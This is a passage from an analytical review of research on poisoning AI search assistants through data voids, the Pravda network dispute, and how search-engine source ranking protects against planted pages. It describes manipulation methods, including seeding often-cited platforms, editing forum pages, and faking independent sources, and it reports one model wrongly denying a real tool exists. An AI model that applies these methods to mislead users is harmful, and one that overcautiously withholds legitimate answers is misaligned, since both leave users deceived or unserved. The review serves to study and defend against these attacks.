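The study assumes priming, so it doesn't cover a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming Ulvexa. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, successes rose from 52 to 65 out of 168. Asking the assistant to look for newer discussions raised them only to 57. These increases are small, but they suggest that priming affects the answer as well as leading people to ask the question.

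The experiment probably underestimates the danger in one respect, because each void contained only one planted page, whereas a real manipulator could publish several that appear to confirm each other.

The experiment included no proper comparison with well-covered subjects. One page attached its invented claim to the Epstein files, which had been widely reported, and it reached one answer out of nine. That fits the idea that abundant coverage protects an assistant, but it's only one page. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for them.

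### Getting into the search results

The experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat. The researchers ran it on the live web in March and April 2026 with ten services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and several of the main Chinese assistants. In their broadest test, they invented ten harmless subjects, among them a toy, a theme park and a late-night soymilk stall. For each subject, they published three posts on public platforms that the services already cited often, then asked the services about it every day for a week.

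Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited one of the posts and 28.8 percent repeated an invented detail from them. The second figure is useful because it doesn't depend on links. Nine of the ten subjects reached at least one service, and one reached eight of the ten. The tenth subject, an aroma storage box, reached none, apparently because the services misread its name or rewrote it as something else. Query rewriting can therefore keep out a planted page by accident. DeepSeek never cited any of the posts.

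This 32 percent is close to Guerra and colleagues' 31 percent partly by coincidence, since Liu and colleagues used three posts per subject and a different set of services. In both experiments, though, it mattered where a page was published. In a separate test on obscure travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put matching posts on platforms that AI services cited often and on sites they rarely or never cited. The posts on the often-cited platforms reached the answers first in all five comparisons. In one comparison, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no citations after a week. Guerra and colleagues' neglected pages failed in much the same way.

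Liu and colleagues also come closest to a comparison with a well-covered subject. They published articles about an invented engineering concept, and others that took a side on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. From the day a service first cited one of the articles, its answers about the invented concept repeated a planted detail 32 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for the question about programmers.

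Existing coverage probably explains some of that gap, but a third subject doesn't fit that explanation. An invented ergonomic keyboard was just as new as the engineering concept, yet planted details appeared in only 4.7 percent of the answers about it. The questions were about choosing and buying a keyboard, which an assistant can answer from pages about real keyboards. A new name therefore doesn't guarantee a data void if an assistant can answer the question without it. All three rates exclude the services that never cited the articles. Across all answers in the first week, 17.5 percent contained a citation and 7.5 percent contained a planted detail.

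A marketing firm or a single reporter can get a planted page into an AI answer. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique. Within an hour of the firm finishing the job, the Chinese assistant Doubao was citing one of the firm's posts and repeating the made-up details. Months earlier, a BBC reporter had used one made-up page to get ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to praise the reporter's hot-dog eating, a case discussed by readers of Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Single cases like these show that the attack can work but are little evidence of how often it does.

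### After the page has been retrieved

Experiments on the live web measure Zou and colleagues' two conditions, retrieval and generation, together. In a simulation, researchers can guarantee that the model retrieves the planted page and focus on what the model does with it.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, published in March 2026, reports tests of both approaches on the same questions. The tests used search agents, models that run a series of searches to work out an answer. Salesforce built them on gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, and had them search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. When Salesforce forced a false document into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer about 80 percent of the time. When the larger agent had to find the document among more than 100,000 others, it gave the planted answer 22.9 percent of the time. If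 a retrieved document was equally persuasive in both tests, the agent must have found it for a little under a third of the questions.

After reading the false document, the agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer has been poisoned. The percentages probably don't apply to ordinary use, because Salesforce chose difficult questions that other models had already got wrong and planted those wrong answers. Even with clean documents, the larger agent answered only 21.9 percent of the questions correctly.

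In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested models that had no background knowledge of a subject but could find good pages about it. They generated thousands of articles about invented people, companies and events, and discarded questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Several independent articles supported each true answer. When they put one false article at the top of the first set of results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, even though it could search and read for up to 100 rounds. It rarely looked much further when sources disagreed. Adding good pages to a data void may therefore not be enough if the model stops at the first convincing one. However, Shah and Ozgur tested models that are now old, and they put the false article only in first place.

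Background knowledge seems to help at least some models resist a planted page. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that the web covers reasonably well. They replaced the top result in a saved page of Google results with an official-looking page promoting a particular product or service, and counted the attack as successful only if the model recommended that product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini never did. Gemini 3 Flash, which Guerra and colleagues also used, had the highest rate at 27 percent, compared with an average of 14 percent.

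The choice of model mattered a great deal in this experiment, although Guerra and colleagues couldn't detect any effect in theirs. The two results are compatible. Guerra and colleagues tested only three assistants and counted links, while Chen and colleagues measured recommendations, which depend more on the model's judgment. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment also had other results to compare with the planted page, and a careful model can use them. Chen and colleagues describe Claude flagging the planted results as possibly coordinated and answering from the rest.

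Planting more pages was more effective, provided they looked like different sources. Gemini 3 Flash followed a recommendation 39 percent of the time when one source made it, 55 percent when two apparently independent sources did, and 77 percent when three did. Repeating a single source or changing the pages' position in the results made little difference. This suggests that Guerra and colleagues' single-page figures are towards the low end of what a determined manipulator could achieve.

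A manipulator can also target a subject that already has plenty of pages by adding text to one of them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write long reports. On popular subjects such as restaurants and investments, the agents kept returning to the same few forum threads and other pages that the public can edit. The researchers simulated adding a short promotional sentence to one of those pages. When a search returned the altered text, the report mentioned the promoted name 38 to 51 percent of the time. This attack does not require a data void, but the manipulator must be able to add text to a page that the agents already use.

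Accurate planted documents can also make answers worse, so fact-checking them would not prevent the harm. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at worst.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test particularly relevant to data voids. They asked which "skill", an add-on that gives an AI agent new abilities, a user should install, and planted three sources recommending an invented one, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never been misled by planted results on familiar subjects, recommended the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases. GPT-5.5, a newer and larger model, did so in 16. Chen and colleagues had noticed that the GPT models searched little and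 seemed to rely on their training, which would explain why they did well on familiar subjects and badly here.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake skill every time, but its caution also made it unhelpful when no pages had been planted. In ten such tests, the researchers asked it about skills for OpenClaw, a real agent program. It never gave a useful answer, and in eight of the tests it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill existed.

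## Deliberate manipulation or plain scarcity: the dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case outside researchers' experiments is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. AI assistants have cited these sites, but there is a dispute about why. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, attributes this to a deliberate campaign to manipulate AI systems. Researchers from Manchester and Bern think assistants mostly cite the sites when hardly anyone else has written about the subject.

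### Sites with few readers

The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites publish nothing original. Software copies items from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them and posts them on sites dedicated to particular countries, languages or public figures. One site covers NATO, another covers Emmanuel Macron and a third is for Basque speakers.

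The theory that the network writes mainly for machines comes from a US nonprofit, the American Sunlight Project (2025), in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*. The nonprofit coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing huge quantities of slanted material so that large language models absorb and reproduce it. It estimated that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, by counting what ten of the network's sites published in 48 hours and scaling up. The estimate is rough, because a single Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. It may well be too low, since the sample left out some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

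Hardly anyone seemed to be reading the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their pictures overlapped and scrolling sometimes failed. Russian propagandists can build a decent website when they want readers, as the state broadcaster RT has done, so the American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect training data.

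This is a reasonable inference but not a strong one. A contractor paid by the article might also produce millions of articles that nobody reads. The American Sunlight Project itself gave two other possible motives that could coexist with grooming: saturating the web so that people come across the claims, and making the claims more believable by repeating them in many places. Some of the material did reach sites that people read. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

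The American Sunlight Project also used the network's age as evidence, dating its creation to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. But a footnote in the same report puts the founding in early 2022, and NewsGuard puts it in April 2022, both before ChatGPT existed. The starting date therefore doesn't support the theory, although the operators could have adopted a new purpose later.

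### Why one test found 33 percent and another 5 percent

NewsGuard tested the theory on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. It published the results in March 2025 as *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025; full text in AI Incident Database, 2025). NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false claims the network had spread, using three prompts per claim: an innocent question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. About 33 percent of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither.

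The network copies everything it publishes from other sources, so a chatbot can repeat one of its claims without having got it from the network. Only 56 of the 450 answers (12 percent) linked to a Pravda article, and some of those answers debunked the claim. Two of the chatbots never showed sources, so the number of answers that used the network could be higher. But NewsGuard's statement that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems" goes far beyond its evidence. The 3.6 million figure is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how much the network publishes.

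Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in October with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site, and four did both. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim but never linked to the network.

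The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or tried to elicit it. When NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no before giving an explanation and sources, wording that invites a chatbot to judge the claim.

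The two groups also counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, which is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted debunks separately, but it did count an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim and merely urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. In 20 of the answers that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the claim, the chatbot called the claim unverified or described conflicting reports. Counting all 20 as failures would raise their figure from 5 percent to about 10, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

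It is harder to judge how much the choice of chatbots mattered. NewsGuard tested six that Alyukov and colleagues did not, and it didn't publish results for each chatbot. It also didn't publish all its prompts or the results for each style of prompt, so outsiders can't directly compare the innocent questions in the two tests.

Finally, several weeks passed between the tests, which is a long time for a recent rumour. One of NewsGuard's claims, that Ukrainian soldiers from the Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, came from a video circulating in February 2025. Fact-checkers then had time to write about it, and NewsGuard's own widely cited report added more pages. By November, when a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried the effigy and Truth Social questions again, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The closing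 of a breaking-news void would explain this result, but so would the companies blocking the network or improving their models, and a quick retest can't separate these explanations.

Neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users receive Russian falsehoods, because both groups started from claims they already knew to be false. NewsGuard's figure is more useful for measuring what happens under pressure, while Alyukov and colleagues' is closer to what happens when someone asks whether a rumour they have heard is true.

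### The argument from narrow questions

Alyukov and colleagues drew a bigger conclusion from where the 34 links appeared. They had divided their questions into three groups: five from NewsGuard; three about broad claims that the mainstream press had covered and debunked, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine; and five that matched very specific Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia.

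| Questions | Answers | Links to Pravda sites | Questions with at least one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims (3) | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims (5) | 160 | 14 | 2 |
| Very specific Pravda stories (5) | 160 | 20 | 3 |

Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. If grooming had worked, links to the network would appear across many kinds of question.
2. The links appeared only on narrow questions.
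3. Narrow questions are those for which reliable pages are scarce.
4. An assistant that cannot find reliable pages uses whatever it does find.

They see little sign of successful grooming, because links were absent on broad questions. They infer that data voids are the likelier cause, because good pages on narrow questions are scarce.

The pattern is less secure than it might seem from 416 answers, because each chatbot tended to behave the same way whenever it received the same question. Copilot linked to the network in all eight runs of three questions, in half the runs of a fourth and in none of the others. Grok-2 supplied the remaining six links, all in response to the question about the Azov effigy. The comparison between broad and narrow questions therefore rests on only 13 questions, three of them broad. If the five questions that produced links had been distributed at random among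 the 13, there would have been about a one in five chance that none of them was broad. The researchers' regression found a statistically significant effect of narrow questions, but it treated every answer as a separate observation.

Scarcity is a plausible explanation for the links, but Alyukov and colleagues inferred it from the questions and did not measure what reliable pages existed. Half of the narrow questions produced no links to the network, and ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to it, so a shortage of good pages isn't enough to make an assistant use bad ones. How the assistant's search system ranks pages and how the model uses them must also matter.

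The weakest premise is that successful grooming would show up across many kinds of question. It seems to assume that a groomed model would have absorbed a general pro-Kremlin outlook in training. But "LLM grooming" also covers planting pages for chatbots to retrieve when they search, and NewsGuard's report was at least as much about that. A campaign aimed at retrieval would succeed mostly on narrow questions, because a Pravda page about fighting in Ukraine competes with thousands of others, while one about 13 laboratories in Armenia has hardly any competition. False training data would probably also have most effect on subjects that little other text covers. Both theories therefore predict that the links would appear only on narrow questions, so finding that pattern gives little reason to prefer one theory to the other.

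Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network is a campaign to target data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. If its operators wanted to exploit voids, they argue, the sites would concentrate on obscure stories. Being selective would make sense if each page cost money to write. With software that copies and translates articles almost for free, it is easier to publish everything and let some of it fill voids. The lack of selection is evidence against careful targeting, but it is not much help in judging whether the operators hope to influence AI.

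Manipulation can also create scarcity. In January 2025, after a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the name had previously referred online to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story. Inventing the pilot also created the data void, because no reliable page could already have described a death that didn't happen.

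The same thing happened in a more prominent case in October 2026, when a fake video accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, and describes the video as linked to Russia.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's March report, called the Hansen case a textbook example of a data void that bad actors exploited, four months before Alyukov and colleagues published their reply. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void on purpose. The two sides still disagree about whether the people behind the Pravda network set out to influence AI, and how much those people have achieved.

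### Evidence of intent

NewsGuard's most quotable evidence is a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist, who told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but not what TigerWeb's staff or funders intended. NewsGuard and The Ukrainian Week (in *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*) both connect Dougan with a different operation, Storm-1516, which makes fake videos and news sites.

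DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the output of certain language models. The researchers looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network helps crawlers by publishing a directory of its pages, but so do ordinary businesses that want to appear in Google. The growth of the archive also depends partly on Common Crawl's choices.

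A page's presence in an archive also doesn't show that a model has learned from it. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model the opening sentence of an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. But it had also stored nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The researchers couldn't test Pravda articles this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its material.

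Internal documents from the operation, such as a contract that mentioned chatbot answers, instructions to staff, or reports to a sponsor on what ChatGPT had said, would settle the question of intent much more directly. Payment records can at least identify the sponsor. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, Anika Collier Navaroli describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. A researcher at the Quincy Institute traced it to an advertising firm that had received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Nobody has published comparable records for the Pravda network's supposed AI campaign.

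Even without documents, the operators' behaviour could provide good evidence of deliberate manipulation. They might have tested chatbots and then rewritten the pages that failed to appear, or shown AI companies' crawlers different text from what human visitors saw. If they published pages for an invented term and only then encouraged people to search for it, that would suggest an attempt to exploit a data void, though the target might be ordinary search users. High volume and few readers have too many other possible explanations to be good evidence.

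### Later audits

Larger audits have since made the Pravda network look like a fairly small part of the problem. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots in five languages and found that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The share was almost a quarter for queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views and just over a tenth for neutral ones. The website Riddle points out that questions about NATO or peace talks led to such sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees, and takes the audit as support for the data void theory. That is odd, because the press has written a great deal about NATO and the peace talks, though those questions might contain narrower voids.

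The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) is the most direct test of how chatbots answer questions in data voids. The British nonprofit wrote questions about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. It put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and examined 128 answers from each about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of these answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

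These figures look far worse than Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent, but "repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim to a source or warned about it. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index says it had not. Mistral once answered, "Yes, as of August 2026", with no warning. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation, which is about as good an answer as the available pages allowed. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28 percent of the time, and Mistral did so 48 percent of the time. That is about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's.

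Those rates are still high, and they come from models much newer than the ones in the 2025 dispute. But they apply only to subjects the researchers chose for being data voids. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied over eight attempts, from saying there was no evidence of a Russian capture to stating the capture as fact.

By contrast, AI assistants rarely cited the Pravda network when asked about a well-covered subject, the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state in 34.6 percent of the answers in Russian, 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian. Only 1 percent of these citations were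 to the Pravda network. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such, though the answers were generally accurate.

The sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation there. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way assistants retrieve pages, partly because the citations didn't increase as the election approached. The lack of an increase is good evidence against a special push before the vote, but weaker evidence against manipulation in general, since a network that publishes at full speed all year wouldn't produce one either.

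The language results also suggest that small languages are not always the most exposed. Latvian has far fewer speakers than Russian, yet answers in Latvian cited hostile-state sources least. Local press coverage of an election may protect a small language better than its total number of web pages would suggest, but that protection may be missing on other subjects. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Those tests asked about different things, so both findings can be right.

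### What this means for defences

If the main problem were one hostile network, the obvious defence would be to identify and block its sites. Some developers already do this for training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian propaganda, including the Pravda sites. Blocking is easier at the retrieval stage because it takes effect without retraining a model.

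The Global Disinformation Index tested blocking on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on search results that included the sites, and with it only one did. The answers agreed with the false claims in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample is too small to show whether the list made a difference. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sources. Blocking a site that copies everything leaves the originals and the other copies in place. NewsGuard sells data for filtering both sites and false claims, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the Global Disinformation Index's result is consistent with it.

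A defence designed for scarcity would count the independent, reliable pages that support an answer, whoever published them. It could work before anyone had identified a new campaign's sites, and it would also catch false claims from people who believe them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass their data-void warnings to the language model and work with news organisations to publish reliable material before it is needed.

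Intent still affects how long such a remedy lasts. When a term is a void only because nobody has written about it, one good page may solve the problem for years. But the page protects only that term, and someone trying to deceive can invent another dead pilot in a few minutes. Nobody has to anticipate the name if the assistant can detect thin evidence. Neither approach, however, would have done much about the Latvian election answers, where assistants cited Russian state media on subjects that other sources had covered well.

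## Source ranking, and whether AI assistants inherit it

Search engines have long ranked pages partly by how trustworthy or established their sites appear. This source ranking puts a page on an unknown site at a disadvantage even if nobody has ever complained about it, whereas a blocklist treats all unlisted sites equally. The engine doesn't need to check the page's claims or find out who is behind it. An AI assistant that takes its pages from a search engine might get the protection of source ranking automatically.

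### How a site earns its standing

Links are the oldest evidence of a site's standing. PageRank is often explained by imagining a reader who wanders the web. In the textbook version, the reader follows a link from the current page 85 percent of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15 percent. A page's score is its share of the reader's visits.

Spammers can exploit the random jumps, because even a worthless page gets a few of them. Suppose a spammer puts up 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the page the spammer wants to promote. Each passes on 85 percent of its score, and together they give the promoted page about 850 times the score of a page with no incoming links.

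In TrustRank, which researchers from Stanford and Yahoo proposed in 2004, the bored reader jumps only to a small set of reputable sites that people have chosen by hand. The spammer's 1,000 pages now have no score to pass on unless a chain of links leads to them from one of those sites. Honest pages that no such chain reaches also get no score. Google doesn't publish its full formula, so outsiders can't tell how closely its own system resembles TrustRank.

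A site's history matters too. An established site has years of links and clicks, and perhaps a record of spam, that a new site lacks. Google also pays thousands of people, called quality raters, to judge samples of search results against written guidelines, which cover the experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness behind a page. Google says the raters' scores don't directly change a page's ranking, but help it decide whether a change to its systems has improved the results. The raters' samples are unlikely to include any particular obscure term.

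### What ranking achieved against spam

The benefit of source ranking is hard to measure because nobody outside a search company can see the results its engine would give without it. But researchers can watch what happens when an engine changes its ranking formula.

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, recorded Google's results for drug-related queries from April 2010 to September 2013 to find hacked websites that redirected searchers to online pharmacies, most of them unlicensed. Someone who searched for "vicodin no prescription" might click on a university's parking services site and land on a pharmacy's site instead. The criminals chose sites that already ranked well, so the university's good standing helped them reach searchers.

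In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality pages. In the following month, the share of results that redirected fell by 2.3 percent and the share of spam on blogs and forums by 2.7 percent (both apparently percentage points). But between April and June the share of redirecting results rose by 15.5 percent, and it peaked at nearly 60 percent of all results in late 2012. It then declined, possibly because browsers had begun to hide the search terms that the simplest redirects relied on. Leontiadis and colleagues don't claim that this caused the decline, but it is at least as plausible an explanation as any change in ranking.

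Over the whole period from November 2010, redirecting sites made up 38.8 percent of the results, unlicensed pharmacies 16.9 percent, sites with health information 7.7 percent and licensed pharmacies 0.2 percent. Redirects also dominated the results for innocent queries such as "prozac side effects", so the figures don't just reflect what searchers asked for. They come from one of the most heavily attacked trades on the web, which makes them a poor guide to the average search. But they show that source ranking can fail badly on a subject with plenty of good pages if attackers can get hold of sites with good standing.

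A more recent study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), found search engines doing better against spam, though they had not defeated it. The researchers collected results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" about every two weeks for most of a year. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time. Review spam sites tended to disappear after an update, usually within two weeks. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect, removing several spam sites entirely. Between updates, pages full of affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when someone buys the product, slowly rose in the rankings again.

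Google resisted spam better than its competitors. Among the sites that appeared most often, Bevendorff and colleagues classed 9 percent as spam for Google, 23 percent for Bing and 31 percent for DuckDuckGo. The figure was only 3 percent for ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words and ignores links. That is weak evidence against source ranking, because ChatNoir searched a fixed collection of popular pages and spammers have no reason to optimise for it. Commercial engines face spammers who adapt and have the money to do so. Search engine optimisation was a $76 billion business in 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

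Source ranking therefore seems to make spam shorter-lived and more expensive, but it doesn't eliminate it. This still helps a lot on popular subjects, where a spammer who loses a place in the results loses most of the audience.

### Why it weakens in a void

Search engines rank a page against the other candidates for a query, so the same page can rank low for one query and high for another. In a toy formula, a page's score is its relevance to the query multiplied by the standing of its site, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is far simpler than a real engine's, and the numbers are invented.

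| Query | Page | Relevance | Standing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered topic | Honest page on an established site | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Covered topic | Planted page | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Data void | Planted page | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Data void | Reputable page on another subject | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

On the covered topic, the planted page matches the query better because its author wrote it for exactly those words, but it still loses heavily. In the void, it wins with the same score. It would need a standing of at least 0.76 to come first on the covered topic, but anything above 0.05 is enough in the void. The standing a manipulator needs is therefore about 16 times lower, although the engine's rating of the site hasn't changed.

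A minimum score of 0.2 would hide the planted page and the reputable page on another subject, but it could also hide a useful page with low standing. Suppose someone asks whether the tap water in a small village is safe, and the village website has published its test results. Few people have ever linked to the site, so its standing is 0.15. With a relevance of 0.95 it scores 0.14, and the engine hides the only page that answers the question.

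A minimum of 0.12 would keep the village and remove the manipulator, but only because the example gives the village slightly more standing. A manipulator could close a gap that small with a few links. Small honest sites and new dishonest ones score similarly on any measure based on links, clicks and age.

The engine could also give standing more weight by squaring it before multiplying. The reputable page on another subject would then score 0.041, beating the village website at 0.021 and the planted page at 0.010. The searcher would get a trustworthy page that doesn't answer the question. A person would notice and try another search. A language model might notice too, or it might base an answer on the irrelevant page anyway, as the tests with accurate but slightly off-target documents suggest it sometimes would.

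Effective ranking moves a planted page down the results but doesn't necessarily remove it. For people, this is nearly as good as removal, because they open only a few links. An assistant that reads all ten results will still read the planted page unless it drops off the list. Other pages can push it off when a topic is well covered, but in a data void there may be no other pages to do so.

### Whether assistants get the same ranking

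Expecting assistants to inherit source ranking assumes that they use a search engine's index, send it queries similar to the ones people type, and rely on the pages it ranks highest. If all three assumptions hold, an assistant should be about as well protected as someone reading the first page of results. That protection would be useful for searches about lawns and headphones, but much less useful for searches about Ulvexa.

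The assumption about the index holds for Google's AI features and partly for ChatGPT. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, note that Grok reports using no outside search provider. A company that builds its own index must also build its own measure of a source's standing, without Google's decades of data on links and clicks.

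An assistant that shares a search engine's index may also not inherit its ranking, because a source's standing affects results only when the indexed pages are put in order. The assistant could keep the engine's order, or it could fetch a large batch of pages and sort them again by how closely they match the question, which would discard the information about standing. Google says its AI features use its ordinary ranking systems. Yet when Zhang and colleagues compared the sites in Google's search results with those cited by Google's AI Mode and Gemini, the sets differed by at least 30 percent.

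Assistants may show different sites from search engines largely because they rewrite users' queries, as ChatGPT did for the biotech researcher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason, but they recorded only the links that users see and couldn't check what the assistants had searched for.

A site keeps its standing from one query to the next, but its competitors change, so the same ranking system protects an assistant much less when a rewritten query falls in a data void. Rewriting can also help. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, describes a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found the source and summarised it in English. Someone searching in English would probably have missed it, however well the engine ranked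 the English pages. So it isn't obvious that an assistant would be safer if it searched in the user's own words.

Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence on whether assistants rely on the highest-ranked pages. In the summer of 2025, they ran 55,936 queries on Google, Bing and six AI services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. Most of the queries were trending search terms or related questions that Google suggested. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while a page of search results averaged 10.3.

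AI assistants seem to favour the sites that search engines favour, but only mildly. Of all the sites that appeared, 38 percent appeared in both kinds of service, 37 percent only in AI answers and the rest only in search results. For any single query, an AI service and a search engine shared less than 40 percent of their sites on average. The shared sites were the top search result 23 percent of the time on Bing and 15 percent on Google, compared with 10 percent if they were spread evenly over ten places.

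Some of the disagreement may be an artefact of the method. Zhang and colleagues collected only the first page of search results, so a site that Google ranked twelfth counts as one that only the AI service found, though it may have good standing and have just missed the first page. A model may also read the top results and then link to something else. On the other hand, the comparison could make the services look more alike than they are, because it matched whole sites. If Google shows one Wikipedia article and ChatGPT cites another, that counts as a match.

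To see whether the sites that assistants choose have lower standing, Zhang and colleagues looked up each site's position in Tranco, a public popularity ranking of websites in which 1 is the most popular. They also counted how many of the sites at least two security companies had flagged as malicious.

| Service | Median popularity rank of sites | Sites flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 0.32% |
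| Google search | 746 | 0.23% |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 0.23% |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 0.25% |
| Bing search | 2,412 | 0.42% |
| Grok | 2,507 | 0.34% |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 0.26% |
| Copilot Search | 3,912 | 0.34% |

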